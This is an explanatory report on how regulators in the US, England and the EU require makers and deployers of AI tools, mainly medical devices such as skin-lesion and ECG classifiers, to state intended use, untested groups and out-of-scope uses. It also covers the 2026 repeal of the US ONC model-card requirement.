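# How regulated professions require AI tools to disclose the limits of their competence

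## What is an AI tool's scope, and how can a rule make the tool state it?

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers need a license or registration to give certain kinds of advice, and the body that grants it can discipline those who take on work beyond their competence. AI tools now do some of these professionals' work. Regulators have begun to require the companies that make these tools, and the hospitals and firms that use them (the deployers), to state what a tool is for, warn users where it fails, or pass some cases to a person. The requirements differ between professions, but all rely on some idea of a tool's scope, meaning the tasks, people and conditions it covers.

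DERM, a product of the company Skin Analytics, sorts pictures of suspicious skin lesions for England's National Health Service (NHS). A member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software assigns it to one of seven types, from melanoma to benign. A patient with a "benign" result leaves the urgent cancer pathway. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case. The tool's intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and conditions for which its maker offers it, covers people aged 18 or over, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). (NICE is the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt.)

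Suppose a clinic uploads a close-up of a mole on a nine-year-old's arm. The picture does not show the patient's age, so unless someone has built in an age check, a classifier of this kind will assign the mole to one of its seven types as it would for an adult. A "benign" result will look the same on the screen for both patients.

### Three meanings of "out of scope"

Someone who calls the child's photograph out of scope might mean that the maker does not offer the tool for children, that nobody has measured how the tool performs on children, or that the answer is likely to be wrong. Quite often only some of these are true. For a nine-year-old all three could well be true, which makes it easy to treat them as one property.

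Whether a tool may be used depends on the task as well as the patient. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published an order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, on devices that help physicians trained in skin cancer to evaluate a lesion they already find suspicious. Some commenters also wanted to use the devices for general screening and triage. The FDA answered that these tasks fall outside the intended use and that it would need more data to allow them. DERM, however, is used for triage in England. The same mole on the same adult can therefore be in scope for one product and out of scope for another, depending on how the clinic plans to use the result. Even accurate work can be out of scope. For example, a chatbot that gives a tenant correct advice about an eviction notice may be doing work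 that the law reserves to lawyers.

A maker can also have permission to market a tool for a group of patients without having tested it on them. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the approval documents of 876 AI devices and found 149 with labels that covered children. For 22 of the 149, the validation data came from adults only. For another 99, the documents did not show whether the data included any children. The reverse also happens. Twelve devices without a pediatric label had children in their validation data, though this is a weaker example because some of the labels did not mention children at all, which is different from prohibiting use on them.

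An AI tool that has not been tested on children is usually less reliable for them than for adults. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that ran adult-trained imaging tools on children, and all but two reported worse performance. Tools that found 68–100% of lung nodules in adults found 26–68% in children, and results were worst in children aged two and under. Some of the studies used the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the count of 20 suggests. The findings agree with an experiment in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, which trained models to detect enlarged hearts on four sets of adult chest X-rays and then ran them on healthy children under 11. False alarms were more common the younger the child was.

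The evidence on skin tone is less clear. One of the main DERM studies included no patients with black skin, and in another they made up 1%. NICE's committee saw company data in which DERM missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but judged the data too scarce to support a conclusion and asked for a healthcare professional to review these patients' results. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) attributes the failures of dermatology models in new populations mostly to a change in the mix of diseases, and less to skin tone. If that is right, a warning only about skin tone omits the more important factor, the mix of diseases.

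A tool can also be weak on cases that its developers did test. *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared an algorithm with dermatologists on lesions from several hospitals. The algorithm was more accurate overall, but it did worse on lesions under 6 mm across, while the dermatologists were fairly consistent at all sizes. Small moles on adults are ordinary cases for a melanoma tool, so a check on intended use would not flag any of them.

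### Why licensed professions care

Human professionals have a duty to know where their competence ends. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in *Good medical practice* to "recognise and work within the limits of your competence", to consult colleagues where appropriate, and to refer a patient to another practitioner when this serves the patient's needs. In the United States, the American Bar Association's *1.1 Competence* (2023) includes a comment on the model competence rule that lists the factors that decide whether a lawyer is competent in a matter, including whether the lawyer could feasibly refer it to, or consult, a lawyer of established competence in the field. States adopt such rules for themselves, and the same comment appears in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016).

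Financial planners have the most explicit rule about scope. As of April 2025, the CFP Board's *Code of Ethics and Standards of Conduct*, which binds holders of a widely used US planning certificate, gave a planner who lacked competence in an area four options: acquire the competence, get help from someone who has it, limit or end the engagement, or refer the client elsewhere. The planner also had to describe to the client any requested services the planner would not provide, which is in effect a duty to disclose one's own scope.

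Software has no such duty and no license to lose, so the duty exists only if a rule places it on the maker, the deployer or the professional using the tool. The CFP Board placed part of it on planners by requiring them to have a reasonable understanding of a technology's assumptions and outcomes and a reasonable basis for believing that the outcomes are reliable. A planner can hardly meet that standard if the maker has published nothing about where the tool fails.

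### Three kinds of rule

Regulators have three main ways to get a tool's limits in front of someone.

| Kind of rule | Who gives the information | To whom | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeling | The maker | The deployer and the professional user | Before use, in instructions and warnings |
| Intended-use statement | The maker | The regulator, then buyers and users | Before the product goes on sale |
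| Deferral or filtering | The tool, or the staff who run it | The user, patient or client | Filtering at intake, deferral when the case comes up |

The FDA's Federal Register order, in effect since April 24, 2026, sets detailed requirements for labeling, which is all the written information that accompanies a product. The maker of a covered skin-lesion device must describe the patients whose data were used to develop the algorithm and report accuracy for each clinically relevant subgroup. It must also state the device's limitations and name any subpopulations for whom the device may not perform as expected or has not been validated. This last requirement distinguishes "untested" from "likely to be wrong" more carefully than many rules do.

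An intended-use statement, usually printed in the labeling, determines what the maker has to prove and what the regulator reviews. It therefore has consequences even if no clinician reads it, while a warning deep in a manual depends much more on being read. A physician who uses a medical product for a purpose or patient that its labeling does not cover is using it off-label.

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person without giving an answer. Filtering happens earlier, when someone turns away cases the tool is not meant for. DERM's users already filter out about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway as ineligible, for reasons such as hair over the lesion or a position on a palm, sole, nail or mucous membrane. NICE's condition for people with black or brown skin is milder than deferral, because the tool may still produce a result, which a professional then reviews. NICE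 last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

For the nine-year-old, the first two kinds of rule only put the words "18 or over" in a document. A filter could be a date-of-birth field that blocks the upload, even if nobody in the clinic remembers the age limit. Age is easy to filter because it is already in the patient's record. But the record doesn't include whether a lesion is of a kind missing from the model's training data, so a filter for that would need some statistical way to detect unusual inputs.

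### From disclosure to outcome

A written limit helps a patient or client only if someone knows the limit and states it, and the user sees the statement, understands it and acts on it. The user also needs a better option to turn to.

Plenty of limits fail at the start. A maker that never tested its tool on children cannot report how it does on them, beyond admitting that it does not know. Many do not go even that far. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the indications-for-use statements of 948 AI devices and found that 565 gave no patient age at all. The general US labeling regulations for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions on age. Only 42 devices had labels specifically for patients under 18. (The figure of 149 from Brewster and colleagues is probably higher because it takes in generic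 "all ages" labels.)

A stated limit may be in a PDF that the person looking at the result has never opened. The FDA has sometimes addressed this directly. Its order for one type of image-analysis software, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, requires makers to show certain limitations in the software's user interface as well as in the labeling. To address understanding, the skin-lesion order in the Federal Register requires a human factors assessment, which tests whether the intended users can operate the device safely. This requirement is sensible, but a physician could pass the test and still not connect "not validated in patients with X" to the patient in the room.

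A user can also understand a warning without acting on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide the user's response into skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A user can be skeptical and never check, or check and miss the error. Most of the experiments they review measured only reliance, so when a warning doesn't work, it is often impossible to tell which step failed.

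The alternative to DERM is a dermatologist, and England does not have enough of them. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England, 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten hospital trusts with no dermatology consultant. In July 2024 the backlog was 441,000 referrals. Dermatologists can still review photographs of many lesions that DERM cannot assess, which reduces the problem. But where the only alternative is a long wait, turning a patient away from an imperfect tool may do more harm than using it.

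### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate are each nearly useless alone. A clinician who ignores the tool completely has an over-reliance rate of zero and an under-reliance rate of 100%, so a warning that scared everyone away from using the tool would appear successful if only over-reliance were measured.

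*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same pair of definitions, but researchers differ on which cases belong in the denominator. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting over-reliance only when the person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Using a similar count, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI misled question-answering teams in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right, and that the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with what the person would have decided alone. Rates from studies with different denominators are not comparable,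 even when they have the same name.

The figures that NICE collected allow a rough estimate of both rates. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so 1,000 lesions on the urgent pathway would include about 60 cancers. If DERM detects 95% of cancers, it marks 3 of the 60 as benign. If it correctly clears 70% of the other 940 lesions, it marks another 658 as benign. A human reviewer then looks at all 661. NICE's assessors estimated that review raises detection from 95% to about 98%, so roughly one of the three cancers (1.2 before rounding) would still be missed, an over-reliance rate of around 40%. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40–50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. Here that would be about 260 to 330 lesions, nearly all of them free of cancer, so the under-reliance rate is also 40–50%.

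These inputs come from different sites, and a reviewer may have a good reason to keep a patient who does not have cancer, such as a rash that needs treatment. Still, one of the two similar percentages represents one or two missed cancers, while the other represents about 300 extra cases for dermatologists. The company charges £17 for a review by its own dermatologist, so checking the 661 results would cost about £11,000 before any NHS dermatologist sees the overturned ones.

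## What must the label of an AI medical device say about its limits?

A hospital needs to know where an AI tool is weak to decide how closely to check its results. For a medical device, the main place to find this information is the labeling, which both US and European law base on the maker's intended use.

### Why intended use comes first

Broadly, US federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intent mainly from the maker's labeling, advertising and other statements, so very similar programs can be classified differently. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on programs that advise clinicians, mentions software that analyzes images of the retina to control entry to a secure building. That software is not a device, but a program that searched the same images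 for signs of eye disease would be.

Intended use also affects how much evidence the maker needs. The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and class III devices generally need clinical evidence before they go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most through a class II route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the maker has to show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, comparing intended use, technology and test performance. Adding a patient group or task to the intended use can require a different comparison product or more data.

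This gives makers a reason to write narrow statements, but a vague statement is also easy to write, and it doesn't limit the market for the device. Makers often seem to choose vague statements, since more than half of those that Zapotoczny and colleagues read gave no patient age.

### Where radiology software may fail

Class II devices often have to meet "special controls", which are binding requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device. The eCFR (2026), the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains five sets for radiology software with nearly the same sentence on limits. The labeling must describe "situations in which the device may fail" or may perform below the expected level, and the examples given are poor image quality and certain subpopulations. (The version for triage software drops an "or" and so refers to poor image quality *for* certain subpopulations,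 presumably by accident.)

| Section of 21 CFR | What the software does | Patients the labeling must describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 892.2055 | Takes measurements from images, with planned updates to the model | Those for whom the maker validated it |
| 892.2060 | Helps judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer | Those for whom it is indicated |
| 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Those for whom it is indicated |
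| 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | Those for whom it is indicated |
| 892.2090 | Finds and characterizes fractures, lesions and other disease | Those for whom it is indicated |

The last column matters because a tool can be indicated for patients who were barely represented in its test data, as is the case with many pediatric labels. All five sections also require a summary of the test data, so a careful reader could find the gap by comparing that summary with the indications. Section 892.2055, which the FDA published in June 2026, requires the label to state the validated population directly.

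The rules also make it harder for a maker to claim ignorance of its device's limits. The test data must contain enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate the device's performance for each one. However, the FDA and the maker still have to agree on which cohorts are important, and the maker has to describe failures only "as applicable".

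Some limits are part of the definition of the device type, which makes them harder to ignore than a warning. Triage software under section 892.2080 may not remove cases from the reading queue, and normal care remains the default for every patient. A product that removed normal-looking scans from the queue would not belong to this type, regardless of its warnings.

An AI model can change after the hospital has read the label. Under eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* (2026), which covers the newest of the five types, the maker sets out in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test them. The labeling must then include a version history, current performance, and an explanation of how users will hear about each change.

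These requirements do not guarantee that anyone follows the label. Before the FDA finalized the rule for medical image analyzers in the Federal Register (2020), a commenter asked for quality assurance requirements, periodic retraining of clinicians and, where necessary, data collection after sale. The special controls in section 892.2070, which cover what the maker tests and writes, include none of the three.

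### The 2025 draft guidance

Each set of special controls applies to a single device type. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI devices in general and recommends what a maker should submit to the agency and put in the labeling.

Under the draft, the labeling should state that the device uses AI and explain how the AI serves the intended use. It should describe the inputs, including compatible equipment and any preparation required of the user, and explain what the output means and how to use it. The maker should also describe the development and test data and report performance for important subgroups, by patient characteristics, site and equipment. The maker may need to define terms such as "sex", because a hospital and a maker may both have a data field with that name when one records sex at birth and the other records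 what the patient reports.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that labeling describe "all known limitations", including those too mild to justify a formal warning. Its example is a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A clinician would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis. The FDA also encourages makers to put important information on the screen when the user needs it. If a maker relies on information to control a risk, its usability evaluation should show that users can find and apply that information.

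The word "known" excludes any weakness that the maker never looked for. The example model card in Appendix E partly fills this gap. A model card is a short, structured document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it should not be used. The FDA's version has separate lines for known biases and failure modes, patient groups that are poorly represented in the data, and circumstances in which the input will not match the data used in development and validation. A maker can complete the second line by counting patients, even if it has found no failures. The FDA based the card's order and format on user research, and suggests that digital cards let readers expand one section at a time.

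The draft does not require a model card, and the FDA does not want makers to treat the example as a template. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from the FDA's device center, listed the final version as a second priority, but it did not appear that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and that there was still no final version as of early December. Even a final version would only make recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind makers except where it restates a law or regulation.

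Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request, has no settled labeling rules of its own. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no FDA-authorized generative AI device. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based".

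### One label, line by line

The 2025 draft ends with a complete example of a public summary and model card for a fictional product that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The software analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The FDA wrote the example, so it shows roughly what the agency regards as good disclosure.

| Line in the summary or card | What it rules out or warns about | Who has to apply it |
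| --- | --- | --- |
| For patients "above the age of 22" | Younger patients | The user; the summary describes no age check |
| Compatible ECG machines A, B, C and D | Recordings from other machines | Probably the hospital, at installation; the summary mentions no check on the machine |
| The ECG must meet input requirements | Recordings that fail the quality checks | The software, which shows an error message and gives no result |
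| Not a stand-alone diagnostic device | Diagnosing from the result alone | The clinician, with a reminder in the result text |
| A negative result should not rule out further tests in high-risk patients | Treating a negative result as final | The clinician, who has to know who is at high risk |
| Validation excluded patients with pacemakers | Nothing; the indications do not mention pacemakers | A reader who notices the exclusion in the study description |
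| Only 10% of participants were under 40 | Nothing; performance in this group may be uncertain | The clinician |

Only the input-quality line describes a limit that the software enforces. Products that reject inputs have their own requirements. The card lists "using the model in an unsupported patient population" as a risk, but its listed controls are clinical validation, software testing, human factors testing and labeling. None of these would stop a nurse from running the software on an unsupported patient, such as a 19-year-old.

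The most worrying limit is that the validation study excluded patients with pacemakers. The indications cover a 70-year-old with a pacemaker, so the use is on-label, but nobody has measured how well the tool works for such patients, and a pacemaker can change the ECG. The card mentions the exclusion only when describing the validation study, and a clinician in a hurry would probably read only the indications.

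Even the age limit is slightly uncertain. The indications cover patients "above the age of 22", a comparison table gives "22 and above", and the study excluded people under 22. The table includes someone who is exactly 22, but the indications, read literally, do not. The difference is small, but a programmer turning the label into an automatic filter would have to decide whether to include 22-year-olds.

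The card's warning about people under 40 also looks misplaced given the subgroup figures. People under 40 made up 10% of the 25,000 patients, or 2,500 people, while Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3%, or 75 people. The card has no warning about the smaller group. If 20% of that group had the disease, as in the whole sample, the tool's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) would be estimated from about 15 cases, and the 95% confidence interval would span roughly 40 percentage points. The FDA tells makers to print confidence intervals with every result, so a reader of a real summary could at least see the uncertainty.

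The line on high-risk patients is well founded, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of patients like this one who have the disease. The chance that a patient with a negative result has it anyway is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

where specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the tool correctly clears. In the example, sensitivity is 84%, specificity is 83% and *p* is 20%, which gives about 5%. For a patient whose symptoms and family history put *p* at 50%, the same negative result leaves a 16% chance of disease.

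The label does not warn about the opposite problem, that most positive results could be wrong where the disease is rare. The study included only patients who had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) within 30 days after their ECG, and doctors presumably had reasons to order many of those scans. With 20% prevalence, the tool flags 168 true cases and 136 people without the disease per 1,000, so 55% of positive results are correct. The FDA's plain-language explanation states the 20% assumption, but the indications do not restrict the tool to patients like those in the study. A clinic could screen all its adult patients, and every one of them could be on-label. If 2% had the disease, there would be about 17 true positives and 167 false ones per 1,000, and only 9% of positive results would be correct.

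Real products can have limits that are even harder to turn into a filter. The FDA (2023) cleared Overjet's Periapical Radiolucency Assist, which helps dentists find dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, for use on permanent teeth in one type of close-up X-ray. A nine-year-old usually has both baby and permanent teeth, so the intended use covers only some of the child's teeth, and a filter based on date of birth could not separate them.

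### Staying outside device law by explaining the advice

A maker can avoid device labeling altogether if its software is not a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's current interpretation dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version it had issued three weeks earlier. The software must meet all four conditions:

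1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or caregivers remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

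DERM and the Disease X tool would fail the first condition however much their makers disclosed. Software that reads a patient's record and suggests drugs could meet it, in which case the fourth condition matters most. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended use, users and patients, listing the inputs and their required quality, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients, and should report study results so that they reveal groups with "untested or highly variable algorithm performance".

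The FDA also recommends that the software's output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values for the individual patient. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was absent from the record. In another, software uses a patient's average daily step count to suggest follow-up for chronic lung disease, and points out days with no data. A clinician can use such a notice immediately, but would have to check whether a general statement about missing data applied to the patient.

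The condition works as a disclosure rule because makers have a strong incentive to meet it. A maker that explains its product well enough needs no FDA clearance. But the FDA does not review the explanation before sale, so the maker decides whether it has disclosed enough, and the agency can object only later. The guidance suggests usability testing only "in some cases". A separate federal rule for health-record software has also dealt with disclosure for some of these tools.

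It is also unclear what counts as the basis for a recommendation. In its 2025 draft on AI devices, the FDA accepted that it may be impossible to explain completely the basis of a complex neural network's recommendation, even to a user with full information about the network. If so, it is hard to see how a clinician could review the reasoning behind such a tool's advice. The 2026 guidance nevertheless lists AI among the methods a maker may describe. In practice, it seems to accept a review of the evidence that the tool works in general and the facts it used about the patient. That is useful, but a clinician could review all of it and still not know why the tool ranked one drug above another. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise notes that makers of complex algorithms may struggle to make them both transparent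 and usable.

The FDA limits the role of disclosure when a decision is urgent. It reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a suggestion, and that automation bias (over-reliance on automated suggestions) grows under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may qualify for lenient treatment, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. As Covington explains, the FDA's 2022 guidance had placed this limit under the third condition, and critics objected that the statute contains no such test. Moving the limit to the fourth condition makes it easier to defend legally, because lack of time does prevent review. But a busy clinician with a routine case may not review the basis either, and the fourth condition requires only that the clinician be able to.

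The 2026 guidance also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees only one option can't compare it with others on the screen, so the quality of the explanation matters more for these products.

### European rules now and in 2028

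In the European Union, Annex I, section 23 of the Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of medical devices to state the devices' limits, whether or not they use AI. The instructions for use must give the device's intended purpose (the EU term for intended use), indications, contraindications, target patients, intended users and performance characteristics. Some lower-risk devices need no instructions if people can use them safely without any. After making the device as safe as it can, the maker must state any remaining risks that users need to know about as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. Section 23 was not written with machine learning in mind and has no equivalent of the FDA draft's detailed list on training data and subgroups.

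The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most AI devices. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to disclosure.

Article 13 requires the maker to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include performance for specific groups of people. The maker must also cover risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which goes beyond the US special controls. If the maker of the Disease X tool could foresee that clinics would test teenagers, it would have to consider what happens when they do.

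Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that a person can oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of over-relying on it, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 then puts duties on the deployer. A hospital must take technical and organizational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. (Article 25 deals with changes of purpose.)

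In the United States, a clinician may choose whether to act on the Disease X label's age limit, "above the age of 22". Under Article 26, a hospital in the EU would need a procedure to make sure its staff observed that limit, even if the software had no age check.

For medical devices, none of the four articles applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarizes the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the new date may keep selling that model without the additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. A maker with an old model and sparse instructions therefore has a reason to keep the design unchanged, although competition will push it to update.

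Trade associations wanted AI requirements for medical devices to come only through the device regulations, and the European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction. The final law kept devices under both sets of rules. According to Taylor Wessing, the May 2026 Omnibus deal that led to it lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where the device rules already impose equivalent ones, but makers must follow both until the Commission does so. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, still a proposal when lawmakers reached the deal, would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

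### Using a device outside its label

US law leaves clinicians largely free to use devices off-label. Under section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A cardiologist may therefore run the Disease X tool on a 19-year-old without the FDA's permission, though malpractice law and hospital policy still apply.

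The maker has much less freedom. If it advertised the tool for teenagers, it would create a new intended use and would generally need a new clearance first. Knowing that doctors use the tool on teenagers does not by itself create a new intended use. During a 510(k) review, if the FDA finds that a use outside the proposed labeling is reasonably likely and could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use in the labeling. This is close to a duty to list out-of-scope uses, but it applies only if the FDA makes a written finding for the particular device.

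The freedom to go off-label makes most sense when a clinician makes a deliberate choice, as with a drug. AI software often runs without such a choice. If a hospital automatically sends every ECG through the Disease X tool, the 19-year-old's is included, and the cardiologist may see the result without realizing that it is off-label. In effect, whoever configured the system decided to use the tool on that patient.

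Decision support software that uses off-label results from another AI tool may also have a weaker claim to meet the second condition for staying outside device law. This is because the FDA generally counts a device's output as ordinary medical information when the clinician has used the device consistently with its labeling.

European law restricts makers in a similar way. Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation prohibits them from suggesting uses outside the intended purpose that was assessed. The AI Act will also apply to deployers, such as hospitals. Under Article 25, a hospital that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the provider, the Act's term for the developer. A hospital could do this by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to propose diagnoses. A hospital also takes on these duties if it makes a "substantial modification"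 to a system that is already high-risk. The Act's definition of that term includes some changes to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

It is less clear what happens when a doctor uses a tool intended for adults on one child. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, so a single unusual case probably does not change it. But the hospital would still have to reconcile that use with its Article 26 duty to follow the instructions, and the Act has no express exception for a doctor's clinical judgment. A hospital that routinely used the tool for all its pediatric scans would be in a much weaker position.

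## Why did the United States require hospital software to list out-of-scope uses, and then stop?

Many of the predictive tools in American hospitals are built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. They estimate risks such as a patient's return to the hospital soon after discharge, or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many of these tools fall outside FDA review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI policy. Since January 2025, a different federal office has required suppliers of health-record software to list each tool's intended and out-of-scope uses. That requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

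### A label as a condition of certification

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for exchanging records, so a developer would struggle to sell them uncertified software. The law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

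ONC used this leverage in a rule called HTI-1, which it finalized in January 2024. Developers had until the end of that year to provide 31 "source attributes," which together made up a model card, for each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in tests, and how the developer would maintain it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists "Out of Scope Use" as a separate attribute next to intended use.

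An imaginary card for a sepsis alert might contain the following.

| Attribute | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Developer and funding | The health-record company built the tool and paid for it |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
| Intended use | Prompting a nurse to check the patient |
| Intended patients | Adults on general wards |
| Out-of-scope use | Children; patients in intensive care; decisions to stop antibiotics |
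| Known risks and limits | The score may be too low if staff enter vital signs late |
| Training data | Adult admissions at three large city hospitals |
| External validation | At two other hospitals, the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases, and 20% of alerts were correct |
| Maintenance | The developer rechecks accuracy every year |

A nurse might not see any of this when the alert appeared. HTI-1 required a plain-language description, but the developer could display it directly, put it behind a click, or link to it on another page. The software also had to allow changes to the entries, so a hospital could in principle add what it had learned from its own patients.

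Some of these lines are much more useful to a committee than to a nurse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients on the wards develop sepsis, and the alert catches 30 of them. Since only 20% of alerts are correct, it fires about 150 times, and about 120 of those are false alarms. A hospital can judge in advance whether its nurses have time for the false alarms, and whether they would have noticed most of the 30 cases anyway. It can also switch the alert off on the children's ward. But only someone who knows about the individual patient can apply the warning about late vital signs.

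A label can therefore have institutional readers, who decide whether to buy a tool, switch it on or keep it, and bedside readers, who decide what to do about one patient. HTI-1 made a similar division. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) says the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate the tools. Other staff would only receive the alerts.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this duty included checks for model drift, a loss of accuracy as patients and medical practice change.

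### The repeal and its reasons

In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule known as HTI-5 that would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes only 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Pennic reports that ONC kept the core privacy and security requirements, all of which the proposal would have dropped. But the final rule still deletes the source attributes and the risk-management duty, although Nonalgorithmic says a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label.

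HHS published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The attributes are therefore still mandatory as of early December, though developers have little reason to put much work into them.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists its general aims as reducing the burden on developers and promoting innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons specific to the source attributes: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

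The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), made a longer argument that was partly political. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and, in a new order, told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's AI order. ASTP/ONC noted that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden issued the AI order, but said the two shared many aims. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a comment signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, replied that an executive order cannot by itself justify a change in regulations, and cited court decisions in support.

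ASTP/ONC also relied on a complaint that the rule treated companies unfairly. Developers of certified software had to publish attributes and manage risks, while other technology companies with similar products did not. The agency conceded that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. This is a real weakness of HTI-1, because a hospital choosing between a sepsis alert from its health-record vendor and one from an outside firm might have had a model card for only one of them. Bonta answered that certification influences the whole industry because so many hospitals look for it, and that ONC should not lower its standard to match companies it cannot regulate.

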